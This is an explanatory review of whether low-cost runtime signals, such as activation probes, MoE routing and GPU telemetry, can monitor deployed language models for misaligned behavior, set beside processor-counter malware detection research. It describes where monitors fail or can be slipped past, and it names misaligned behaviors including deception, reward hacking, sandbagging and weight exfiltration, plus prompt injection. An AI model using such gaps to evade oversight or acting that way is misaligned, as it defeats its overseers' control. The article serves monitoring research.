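# Can cheap low-level runtime signals reveal misaligned behavior in deployed AI models?

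## Which signals a running model gives off, and how a monitor is judged

Large language models answer far more requests than people could check, so the companies that deploy them run monitors, which score a model's activity during use and flag some of it for action or review. The usual monitor is a second language model that reads what the user wrote and what the first model replied, then returns a score.

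That second reading is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that using the company's small Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for its larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of inference, the computing that goes into answering requests, by about 25%. A filter as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of inference, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026).

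A running model also produces signals that can be read without a second model. Its processors draw power, and its layers compute intermediate numbers that never appear in the answer. A low-level runtime signal is any measurement taken while a program or model runs, other than the text it reads or writes. The question is whether such signals can be used to monitor, with little extra computation, for misaligned behavior, in which the model itself pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Security researchers have studied a similar question since 2013, when they began testing whether hardware performance counters (processor registers that count low-level events such as cache misses and mispredicted branches) could be used to detect malware.

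### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of stacked layers. The serving software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In the prefill phase, all the prompt's tokens pass through the layers together, and each layer updates every token's vector based on the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the layers again to get the next, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

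An activation is the vector that a layer produces for a token. The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that is often linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a score. On one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a linear probe has 5,377 parameters, according to *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), compared with 27 billion in the model. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025)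 estimates that probes need about a million times less computation than a language model used as a monitor, and Kramár and colleagues estimate more than 10,000 times less. The ratio depends on which language model is used for comparison, but by any of these estimates a probe adds very little computation.

Access is more of an obstacle, because only someone who runs the model or holds its weights can read its activations. A probe also needs training examples, and Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold.

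A second signal is output confidence, measured from the token probabilities at the end of the stack. A model that puts 95% on one token is, in a loose sense, more confident than one that splits its probability between two. The serving software needs these probabilities to choose a token, so a monitor can read them without extra computation. Some providers also return the top few to customers, which makes output confidence the easiest internal signal to get from outside.

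Many large models give off another signal, mixture-of-experts routing, which is the record of which parts of the model process each token. To save computation, each layer in these models contains a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per token. The operator can log the routing with little overhead beyond storage, and others may be able to infer it. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) mentions a host machine that runs part of the model and an eavesdropper who measures power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

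The model picks four of 32 experts in each layer, which allows 35,960 possible sets, so routing across 24 layers could carry at most about 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp lower that ceiling to 206 bits, based on the choices the model actually made. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes only 18 bits. Much of the routing reflects context rather than the token itself, but a decoder that saw only the routing still recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. A monitor that stores routing token by token therefore has no real privacy advantage over one that stores the text.

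Totals over a whole prompt, such as the number of tokens each expert received (its load), reveal less. In *ROUTESCAN*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an audit in which the provider gives a regulator these totals but keeps prompts and answers private. When they tried to reconstruct medical prompts from the totals, they recovered no exact name, date or clinical value, but the totals still weakly indicated whether a prompt concerned cancer.

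Rounding error is a more unusual signal, and it can shift a model's output confidence by several percentage points even when the prompt stays the same. Models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives that next number, but adding the 1 earlier gives exactly 1 because each small number is rounded away separately. In the same paper, Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). The software always chose the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time, but the outputs differed. At one point where two runs diverged, the first gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and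 "know" 46.64%.

The rounding-error signal a monitor would use is numerical sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes when its arithmetic or weights are slightly disturbed. Measuring it requires comparing a run with a reference, such as the same computation in higher precision or with a small disturbance added. Repeating the whole computation takes about as much compute as running the model again. The measurement also requires control of the server, because ordinary serving adds its own disturbances. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers batch requests from many users, and that the order in which GPU programs add numbers depends on the batch size. A user's numerical results may therefore depend partly on which other requests are being served at the same time, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes of many practical serving systems. Hardware also matters, because the matrix units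 in successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs differ in how they carry intermediate digits, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

GPU telemetry consists of readings of a graphics processor's activity, such as power, utilization, memory use or thread counts. Collecting it requires neither the model's weights nor changes to its software, so a data center that only hosts the machines can do it with administrator rights. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the manual for part of the chipmaker's data-center monitoring tool, describes the overhead as low. The tool takes one reading a second by default and one every 100 milliseconds at its fastest. Each reading is an average over the interval and does not identify the operation that caused it. The exporter passes readings to other software every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting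 GPU Telemetry*.

A busy GPU may work on tokens for dozens of users in one second, so an average over that second describes their combined activity. Expert load is also mixed, because each step of generation groups tokens from multiple requests, as *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes. Lv and colleagues got a finer reading by using a developer's profiling tool to count the threads that the GPU launched for each expert, and the count rose linearly with the number of tokens routed there. But NVIDIA tells operators to pause routine telemetry while such a tool runs, and the low overhead it describes applies to the averages. Low-overhead GPU telemetry may therefore be too coarse to follow one request.

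### Misaligned behavior and misuse

Studies of monitors that use little compute do not all try to detect the same thing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates harms by who has the bad intent. Misuse is harm intended by the user, such as a hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure, while misalignment is harm that the AI system "knowingly" causes and its developer did not intend. For example, a misaligned model might give confident answers that it knows are incorrect but that are good enough to survive human scrutiny. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that a model has absorbed in training. The misaligned behaviors that experimenters study most include deception, reward hacking (earning a high score through a flaw in how a task is graded) and deliberate underperformance on tests. Misuse and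 misalignment can also occur together, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights.

Much of the strongest evidence for monitors that need little compute concerns misuse. The probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are designed to detect help with weapons or cyberattacks, and Lv and colleagues use GPU readings to find harmful prompts. One reason is that developers can generate harmful requests in bulk, while examples of a deployed model deceiving someone on its own initiative are much scarcer and harder to label. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Misuse is also often visible in the prompt, so a monitor can detect it during prefill, before the model has written anything, whereas a misaligned model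 might misbehave on an ordinary request.

Text monitors can fail badly when harm comes from an unexpected direction. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In some transcripts, a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. In others, the harmful instruction was in something the agent read, such as an email, which is called prompt injection. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did barely better than guessing on the injection cases, while monitors that judged the agent's own actions did well on both. Both kinds of attack are misuse by a user or an outsider, not misaligned behavior by the model. Still, the results suggest that success at recognizing harmful requests is weak evidence that a monitor can recognize harmful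 conduct, which is what it must do to detect misalignment.

Researchers who lack examples of misaligned behavior can build an anomaly detector, a monitor that is calibrated only on normal activity and flags departures from it. They can also train the bad behavior into a model themselves, often as a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Both approaches may suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is used on. For example, the internal signals of a planted deception may differ from those of one that a model developed on its own.

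### Catches and false alarms

Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve," summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

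Bad cases are rare in real traffic, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are bad, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the harmless exchanges, or about 100,000, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. On a test set in which half the cases are bad, about 99 in 100 of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

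With a false positive rate of 0.05% and the same catch rate, the false alarms drop to about 5,000 and one flag in 57 is real. That standard is demanding but plausible, since a misuse monitor that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested on Anthropic's production traffic flagged 0.05% of it. Other probes have much higher false positive rates. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) examines probes that detect errors in how a model calls software tools. In models of about 70 billion parameters, their average false positive rate was about 34% at a true positive rate of 90%, which would mean 3.4 million false alarms on the traffic in the example.

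A high AUROC can hide a large number of false alarms. At an AUROC of 0.95, a bad case ranks, on average, below 5% of the harmless ones, which is 500,000 out of 10 million. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to find conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. On the test datasets, at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of these conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects users.

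Researchers have adjusted their measures accordingly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compute the area on a logarithmic scale, between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, which gives more weight to performance at the low end. Pramod and colleagues report the share of bad cases caught at a false positive rate below 10%, which is still lenient by the arithmetic above. They avoid F1, a popular score that combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of flags that are right, because it changes with how common bad cases are, and bad cases are far more common in a benchmark than in real traffic.

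They also judge a monitor on when it raises a flag. Data that an agent has already sent to an attacker cannot be retrieved, so they credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. In the injection cases, that window was typically two messages long. A GPU reading every 30 seconds could easily miss it, even if each reading showed exactly what the agent was doing.

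### Screening in two stages

A false alarm does much less damage if all it triggers is a closer look. In a two-stage cascade, a cheap monitor screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost as

*total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,*

where *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. They leave harmful exchanges out of the sum on the assumption that these make up a negligible part of real traffic.

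In an early version of Anthropic's cascade, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a first-stage model about a third the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the second stage on everything would use. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so escalating fewer cases would save little, and reducing the first stage's compute would save more.

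Low-level runtime signals could serve as a first stage that costs almost nothing, which would reduce the total cost to the second stage's cost for the escalated share. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitoring for AI agents that go off course, applies the formula and counts its first stage as free. That stage sent 25.8% of the agents' steps to a language model, for a saving of 74.2%. In the example of 10 million exchanges, a free signal with a false positive rate of 1% would leave about 100,000 for the expensive monitor to read.

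A cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's scores. Cases below the lower threshold count as harmless, cases above the upper one count as harmful, and a language model decides the rest. With about 8% of cases sent to the language model, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. This is probably because the two make different mistakes.

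In the simple version, every exchange that the first stage does not escalate counts as harmless, so the first stage also limits the catch rate. If it misses ten of the 100 bad exchanges, the second stage can catch at most 90. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds inputs that the weak first-stage monitor reliably scores as harmless does not have to get past the strong second-stage one.

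## Laboratory studies of malware detection with processor counters

The longest-running attempts to detect bad behavior from low-overhead runtime signals use the hardware performance counters in ordinary processors. Chipmakers include these counters to help programmers find out why their code is slow. Classifiers trained on the counts have often separated malware from harmless programs very well in the laboratory. These classifiers ignore a program's code and output and use only the side effects of running it, as a monitor based on GPU telemetry would.

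### From event counts to a verdict

A modern processor can count hundreds of kinds of event, but only a few at a time. In *On the Detection of Kernel-Level Rootkits Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Singh, Evtyushkin and colleagues (2017) used two Intel processors that offer 468 and 519 kinds, with four counters per core. Researchers get around the limit by running the same program repeatedly and counting different events each time. In *Analyzing Hardware Based Malware Detectors*, Patel, Sasan and Homayoun had 44 kinds of event to count and eight counters, so they ran each program six times. They took a reading every 10 milliseconds.

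Each reading becomes a feature vector, a row of numbers with one entry per kind of event. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a harmless program's vector begins with 1,870,076 processor cycles, 1,661,525 instructions and 26,132 cache references, while a piece of malware's begins with 5,097,510, 5,823,364 and 59,228. The researchers label every vector by the program it came from and train a classifier on them. A common choice is a decision tree, which sorts vectors through a series of yes-or-no tests on individual counts. They then test the classifier on programs that they kept out of training, because one program can produce identical vectors, and a random split would put copies in both the training and the test data.

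Patel and colleagues tested 11 classifiers on 52 harmless and 57 malicious Linux programs. Most classifiers were more than 80% accurate when given counts of 32 kinds of processor event, and most stayed above 80% with only four kinds. The simplest classifier, which applied a single rule to the number of branch instructions, also exceeded 80%. The test set had only about 33 programs, so each program accounted for about three percentage points of a classifier's accuracy.

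Counting events slows a program very little, because the hardware does it anyway. Most of the slowdown comes from interrupting the program to read the counters, and it depends on how often that happens. In *Overcoming the Intuition Wall*, a Columbia University dissertation, Demme (2014) measured a slowdown of 24.7% on an Intel machine when the counters were read every 10,000 cycles. The slowdown largely disappeared at one reading every 50,000 cycles. Running the classifier adds a little more time. In tests by Patel and colleagues, one decision took between 0.6 and 0.9 milliseconds in software, while the single-rule classifier took less than 10 nanoseconds as a dedicated circuit. Demme also suggested using the counters as the first stage of a two-stage cascade.

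Researchers also expected the method to be hard to fool. Antivirus software typically searches files for known strings of code, and malware writers evade it by rearranging the code without changing what it does. One Android family in Demme's collection, AnserverBot, came in 187 variants. Rearranging the code should affect the counts less, because programs run in phases with characteristic patterns of activity. For example, a program that secretly records a phone's location has to start the GPS, wait for a signal, decode the data and send it out, however its code is arranged. Attackers also control the counts only indirectly. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2014) points out that it is easier to change a file name than to set a cache hit rate precisely while keeping an attack working.

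A detector built into the chip could also run beneath the operating system, where malware could not switch it off. *Anti-Virus in Silicon*, by Tang, Demme and colleagues, describes a prototype of such a unit. The experiments below lacked this protection because they all collected their readings through ordinary software.

### Known malware in new variants

Demme and colleagues at Columbia published the first of these studies in 2013, and the dissertation gives the full account. They gathered 503 malicious and 210 harmless programs. Most of the malware was for Android phones, and the rest was for Linux. The Android programs ran on a development board with two ARM processor cores. Every 25,000 cycles, the team read six counters for events such as memory reads, memory writes and branches, which produced nearly 368 million readings. Three people used the apps in arbitrary order with a live internet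 connection, and the team wiped the storage between malware families.

For each malware family with several variants, the team trained the classifier on a third of the variants and tested it on the rest. The harmless apps in the test were also new to the classifier. Single readings produced too many false positives, and so did readings pooled over each short turn that a program gets on the processor. The team therefore averaged the scores over a whole thread (a part of a program scheduled as a unit) or a whole app.

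Demme reports nearly 90% accuracy with 3% false positives for some mobile malware. Decision trees did best of the four types of classifier, ahead of nearest-neighbor methods, random forests and small neural networks. Results varied widely by malware family. With a false positive rate of at most 10%, the classifier flagged 96.6% of AnserverBot's threads, 78.4% of Plankton's and 25% of DogWars', though DogWars had only eight threads.

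The AnserverBot result is good evidence that small changes to malware do not defeat the method, since the classifier was trained on only a third of the variants. But AnserverBot supplied 11,904 of the 14,342 malicious threads in the test. The classifier flagged about 77% of the threads from all the other families combined. It caught every thread in seven families, but those seven had only 41 threads in total. Six of the seven had a single variant, so for those the team trained and tested the classifier on separate runs of the same program.

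The harmless threads were unevenly distributed too, with most coming from netd, an Android system program that manages network settings. The classifiers almost always recognized netd as harmless, and the results got worse when the team left it out. At the level of whole apps, malware families had an average score of 0.59 and harmless apps 0.44, but one harmless app scored 0.55, higher than several malware families.

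Some of the apparent errors may have come from wrong labels. Malware writers often add malicious code to a legitimate app, and the team labeled every thread in such an app as malware because nobody had separated the harmless threads from the malicious ones. If half the threads labeled as malware were harmless, a perfect detector would appear to miss half of the malware. Demme concludes that the study cannot establish how good the method could be.

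### Modeling normal programs only

A classifier trained on known malware may miss a new kind of attack. Tang and colleagues, also at Columbia, therefore built an anomaly detector. They modeled Internet Explorer 8 and Adobe Reader 9, two programs that attackers often targeted at the time, and looked for the moment when an attack takes control of one of them. The program then executes the attacker's instructions while still running under its own name.

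The team read four counters every 512,000 instructions during normal browsing of popular websites and while opening 400 randomly chosen PDF files. Most of the raw counts clustered near zero and an attack moved them only slightly, so the team rescaled them to magnify small differences. They then joined every four consecutive readings into one vector of 16 numbers. A one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around the normal vectors, flagged any vector that fell outside.

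In Internet Explorer, the detector flagged 100% of the readings taken during an attack, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Taking the readings slowed programs by 1.5%. Detection performance depended heavily on the stage of the attack. The AUROC was 0.995 for the small loader that downloads the rest of the malware, but only 0.678 for the opening stage. The opening stage lasts about 2,200 instructions on average, less than 0.5% of one reading, so the normal activity around it masked it. Results for Adobe Reader were generally better, probably because it handles a narrower range of inputs than a browser does.

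Even a false positive rate of 1.1% would produce many false flags, because the detector makes so many decisions. If the team's 2.7 GHz processor completes one instruction per cycle, it fills about 1,300 of the four-reading vectors every second, and the detector would wrongly flag about 14 of them per second of busy browsing. An attack typically lasts for nearly 20 readings, so an operator could wait for several flags in a row before raising an alarm, but the study does not report how many false alarms would remain.

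The detector also relied on some knowledge of attacks. Its model of normal behavior came only from clean runs, but the team chose which events to count by comparing clean runs with infected ones, which would not be possible for an unknown attack. When the detector was moved inside the virtual machine it was monitoring, the AUROC for the loader fell from 0.995 to 0.918, probably because the detector's own activity disturbed the counts.

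Tang and colleagues also tried disguising the attack code to make its counts look more normal, which reduced detection by up to 6.5%. They disguised one kind of event at a time and expected that combining disguises would reduce detection further. They recommended using the detector alongside others.

Processor counters can detect attacks that run no foreign code. Torres and Liu, in *Can Data-Only Exploits be Detected at Runtime Using Hardware Events?*, tested counters on Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory without running their own code on it. A classifier using 12 kinds of event was more than 92% accurate. It learned from examples of both normal and abnormal behavior, so the result does not show that learning from normal behavior alone would have been enough.

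### Rootkits that the counters reveal and one that they do not

A rootkit is malware that alters the operating system to hide an intruder's files, programs or network connections. It is hard to detect because much of its code runs while the operating system handles other programs' requests. In Demme's dissertation, detection was much weaker for two Linux rootkits than for Android malware. Singh and colleagues put the rootkit result at about 70% accuracy with 10% false positives, and they set out to learn which rootkits affect the counters at all.

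The researchers wrote five small rootkits for Windows 7, each of which hid one kind of thing in one way. Four used hooking, which redirects the operating system's internal calls through the rootkit's code. Two of these hooked device drivers and two hooked the table of system calls. The fifth used direct kernel object manipulation, editing the operating system's list of running programs directly in memory. The researchers ran a 45-second test program on clean and infected machines. It requested information a rootkit would hide, such as lists of files and running programs. They counted four kinds of event per run, so a complete record of all 244 took 61 runs.

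The four hooking rootkits clearly changed the counts, and 16 kinds of event stood out. The affected events depended on how a rootkit worked and hardly at all on its purpose. The two rootkits that hooked system calls shared nine of their most informative events, although one hid files and the other hid programs. Two rootkits that both hid files but used different kinds of hooking shared none.

The fifth rootkit had no significant effect on any counter. It had edited the operating system's data before the test program started, so none of its code was running while the team took readings. The operating system followed its usual steps on the false data and returned a false answer. This may be the most relevant finding for AI models, because a standard language model passes each token through the same layers whether its answer is honest or deceptive. Processor activity may therefore reveal very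 little unless the deception changes how much the model computes or which parts of it are active.

Singh and colleagues detected hooking with high accuracy. They trained classifiers on clean runs and on their own five rootkits, then tested them on 100 real samples from five malware families, including Zeus and ZeroAccess. The best classifier, a linear support vector machine, flagged 99.91% of 4,000 infected records and none of 4,000 clean ones. Its training data included none of the real rootkits, so its detection of hooking generalized beyond the five training rootkits. The choice of classifier mattered a great deal, since a decision tree trained on the same data caught only 67.43% of the infected records.

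The clean records for both training and testing came from the same test program, run under the same four kinds of background activity. The false positive rate of zero was therefore measured only under those four conditions. The method also needs counts of 16 kinds of event, but the processor can count only four at a time, so each check takes four runs of the test program. A real detector would need to use fewer events or run on hardware that can count more at once. It would also need a way to stop the rootkit from tampering with the readings.

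### Attacks on the processor's cache

The clearest positive result is for detecting cache side-channel attacks. The cache is a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. An attacking program can repeatedly fill it with its own data and measure which of that data another program pushes out. This gradually reveals what the other program is doing and sometimes exposes its encryption keys.

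Demme tested whether classifiers could distinguish several versions of one such attack from a wide range of ordinary software, including browsers, games and graphics editors. After training on 3,872 normal threads and 12 attack threads, all four types of classifier caught every attack in the remaining two-thirds of the data, with no false positives. The test data included only about 24 attack threads, all from one type of attack and written by the researchers. Demme calls for further study before extending the finding to other types.

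Android malware that steals a contact list uses the same operations as an app that backs one up, and differs only in who gets the data. A cache attack, however, has to disturb the cache repeatedly to work, so the harmful act is itself the kind of low-level event that counters record. Later work includes *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2024), which proposes using counters for system-wide detection of side-channel attacks. But Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, questions whether the published detectors were tested under realistic assumptions.

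### What a controlled comparison can establish

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the programs, the machine and the background activity, then tested whether the counts differed between good and bad cases. A high score shows that the counts contain usable information under those conditions. If a signal is absent even when researchers control the machine and know what they are looking for, as with the fifth rootkit, it is unlikely to appear on a busier computer.

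A detector can score well without researchers knowing why the counter readings differ. Singh and colleagues drafted several explanations of why particular counters responded to particular rootkits, then removed them all because the data could not support them. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict whether a detector will keep working after a software update or on another processor. *A Survey on Hardware-Based Malware Detection Approaches* (Pegoraro Chenet, Savino and Di Carlo, 2024) still lists the link between hardware events and malware among the things researchers need to understand better, along with the remaining classification errors.

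These experiments also don't give a false alarm rate for everyday use. Demme used 210 harmless programs and Patel and colleagues used 52, while a single office computer may run hundreds, many of them updated every few weeks. Research on such detectors continues, and *Silent Blindness* (2026) examines how vulnerable they are to hardware faults. However, the basic claim that counters can detect malware is disputed. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ran 962 harmless and 962 malicious programs and concluded in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* that counters cannot reliably tell the two apart.

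## Re-tests of processor counters under noise, realistic data and evasion

Most of the good laboratory results came from quiet machines, a few hundred programs and malware whose authors had no reason to hide from processor counters. From 2017 onward, several teams ran similar experiments without one or more of these advantages, and detection usually got worse. Better engineering can reduce failures caused by noisy measurements, but not those that occur because the signal never contained the information needed for detection.

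### Counts that vary between identical runs

A detector works best if a program produces the same counts every time it does the same thing. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) checked how far this holds and reviewed 41 security papers from the previous ten years. All 41 recommended counters for security work, only four mentioned that counts vary between identical runs, and none corrected for it. Among papers on performance analysis, high-performance computing and operating systems, more than 45% advised against using counters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between fields, because the team picked the non-security papers from those that mentioned this variation.

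The team measured the errors by running 21 tiny programs whose correct counts a person can work out by reading the code. They ran each one 100 times on three generations of Intel processors, using a single core to keep out other activity. Every program's instruction and branch counts were at least one too high. In the cases the team examined closely, the excess matched the number of times the operating system interrupted the program to supply it with memory.

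Some errors were far larger. One program used a single repeating instruction to store a value in memory a million times. The counters should have recorded 1,000,007 instructions and no branches, but they recorded 253 instructions and 246 branches. When the team wrote the same task as a loop, the counters recorded 2,000,252 instructions against a correct 2,000,007, an error of about 0.01%. The gap between the two versions' counts weakens the hope that counts reflect what a program does regardless of how its code is written.

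Instruction and branch counts are relatively steady. Cache-miss counts also depend on what other programs have left in the cache, so they can differ between runs of the same code. *HPCCFA* (2026), a method for checking that a program follows its expected path, therefore avoids cache events and uses only counts assumed to be fixed for a given piece of code. Malware detectors have usually been less selective about which events they count. Das and colleagues warn that a variation of only 1% to 5% can spoil a detector that relies on small differences between normal and suspicious counts.

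Other programs also cause errors. A counter records events from whatever is running on its processor core, and the operating system switches between programs many times a second. Monitoring software therefore has to save a program's counts at each switch and restore them when the program resumes. Otherwise the record includes other programs' events and lacks some of the program's own. According to Das and colleagues, neither Demme's team nor Tang's saved and restored the counts.

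Das and colleagues measured the damage by following Tang's procedure on 313 malware samples and five ordinary applications, with the processor kept more than 60% busy. One sample, from the Poshkill family, had 11,735 switches in a minute, enough to corrupt about 15% of its feature vectors. The correction raised the classifiers' average F1 score from 87% to 89% when they only had to separate malware from harmless programs. It helped more when a decision tree had to choose among 14 malware families and Internet Explorer. The tree's average true positive rate rose from 74.6% to 82.4%, and its rate for one family, Delf, rose from 62.4% to 94.9%.

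Even with the correction, the decision tree assigned about 16% of Internet Explorer's vectors to a malware family. Das and colleagues concluded that counters were too fragile to be a detector's only source of data.

Taking readings more often did not help either. The team also tested a detector for return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together snippets of a program's existing code. Such attacks cause the processor to mispredict where the program will go next, and the detector took a reading after a set number of mispredictions. It caught 19.2% of the attack windows with a reading after every six mispredictions, 11.7% after every three, 9.2% after every two, and none after every one. Each reading interrupts the processor, and the interruption adds to the counts. The processor also takes a moment to stop, so the reading comes late by an unpredictable amount. Any monitor that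 runs on the machine it measures may have the same trade-off, where more frequent readings give more detail but disturb the measurements more.

### Test programs that the classifier has already seen

A poorly designed test can make a detector look better than it is. In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) listed five weaknesses in the design of eight earlier studies and found at least two in each. Some researchers had counted events with software that follows a program instruction by instruction, which is too slow for everyday protection. Others had used virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a real one's hardware. When Zhou and colleagues ran two benchmark programs both in a virtual machine and directly on the same computer, no event had identical records in the two settings, and for most events the correlation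 between them was low. Most of the studies had also used fewer than 1,000 programs, and none reported how much its scores varied across repeated tests on different samples.

Another weakness was how researchers divided their data into training and test sets. Zhou and colleagues ran each of their 1,924 programs 32 times, which gave 61,568 recordings, or traces. A trace-level split puts a random 10% of the traces in the test set, so an average test trace has about 28 traces of the same program in the training set. A classifier can then score well by recognizing individual programs, which doesn't help it detect new malware. Programs known in advance don't require a classifier, because a digital fingerprint of the file can identify them. A program-level split keeps all of a program's traces in the same set. For this split, Zhou and colleagues trained on 866 harmless and 866 malicious programs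 and tested on the remaining 96 of each.

They list Demme's study among those that used a trace-level split, which is only partly fair because Demme tested on new variants wherever a malware family had several.

The experiment ran on 15 computers with Windows 7 and AMD processors. The malware came from 35 families, and a script sent random clicks and keystrokes to the harmless programs to imitate a user. After each malware run, the computer reloaded a clean copy of Windows. The team used a statistical analysis to choose six of 130 events, then trained six types of classifier. They first tested each type once with each split, then repeated tenfold cross-validation 1,000 times, reshuffling the data each time. In tenfold cross-validation, each tenth of the data serves once as the test set while the classifier trains on the rest. The table gives the mean F1 scores in percent, followed by the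 standard deviation.

| Classifier | Single test, trace split | Single test, program split | 1,000 repeats, trace split | 1,000 repeats, program split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 ± 1.3 | 83.6 ± 2.3 |
| Nearest neighbors | 83.6 | 80.2 | 82.3 ± 1.4 | 82.2 ± 2.2 |
| Decision tree | 83.4 | 80.2 | 82.2 ± 1.4 | 82.1 ± 2.1 |
| Neural network | 78.8 | 35.7 | 74.0 ± 13.2 | 73.7 ± 14.9 |
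| AdaBoost | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.3 ± 2.4 | 73.4 ± 3.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 14.3 | 9.9 | 12.2 ± 2.4 | 12.2 ± 2.6 |

In the single tests, every classifier did worse on programs it had not seen (the program-level split), and the neural network dropped sharply, to 35.7%. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that trace-level splits had inflated earlier results. But over 1,000 repeats the averages barely differ between the two splits, and AdaBoost's is slightly higher with the program-level split. The neural network's low score was mostly an unlucky draw. The spread of scores is clearly wider with the program-level split, by about half or more for the three best classifiers. In this data, the trace-level split hardly raised the average scores, but it made them look more dependable than they were.

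One possible reason is that the 962 malware samples from 35 families include many close relatives. Holding out a program still leaves its relatives in the training set, so the classifier may never have been tested on anything very different from its training data. Holding out whole families would be a stricter test and closer to the task of a monitor for misaligned behavior, which may have to detect behavior that nobody has recorded.

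The scores under both splits are too low for everyday use. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their best detector would flag 198 of the 1,323 program files in a Windows installation. Their estimate confuses the share of flags that are wrong with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless files that are flagged. But the random forest's results on unseen programs imply a false positive rate of about 14.5%, or roughly 190 files, so the conclusion holds. The true rate could be higher, because the team gave the harmless programs internet access but not the malware. They judged that this did not affect the counts, but it may have given the classifiers an extra difference to learn.

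Later work has produced similar scores. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*, trained 18 types of classifier on Linux data with equal numbers of harmless and malicious records. A neural network was 82.3% accurate with 16 kinds of event and 76.6% accurate with only two. The team considers the method promising as an addition to antivirus software. Neither this team nor Zhou and colleagues found that counters carry no information, but they disagree about whether a detector that is right about four times in five is useful. Its usefulness depends on whether a second stage checks its flags.

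### Side effects and meaning

Even with cleaner measurements and fairer tests, a more basic problem would remain, because harmful and harmless programs can perform the same kind of computation. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, while privacy software encrypts files to protect them. The harm depends on who holds the key, and Zhou and colleagues point out that no processor event records that.

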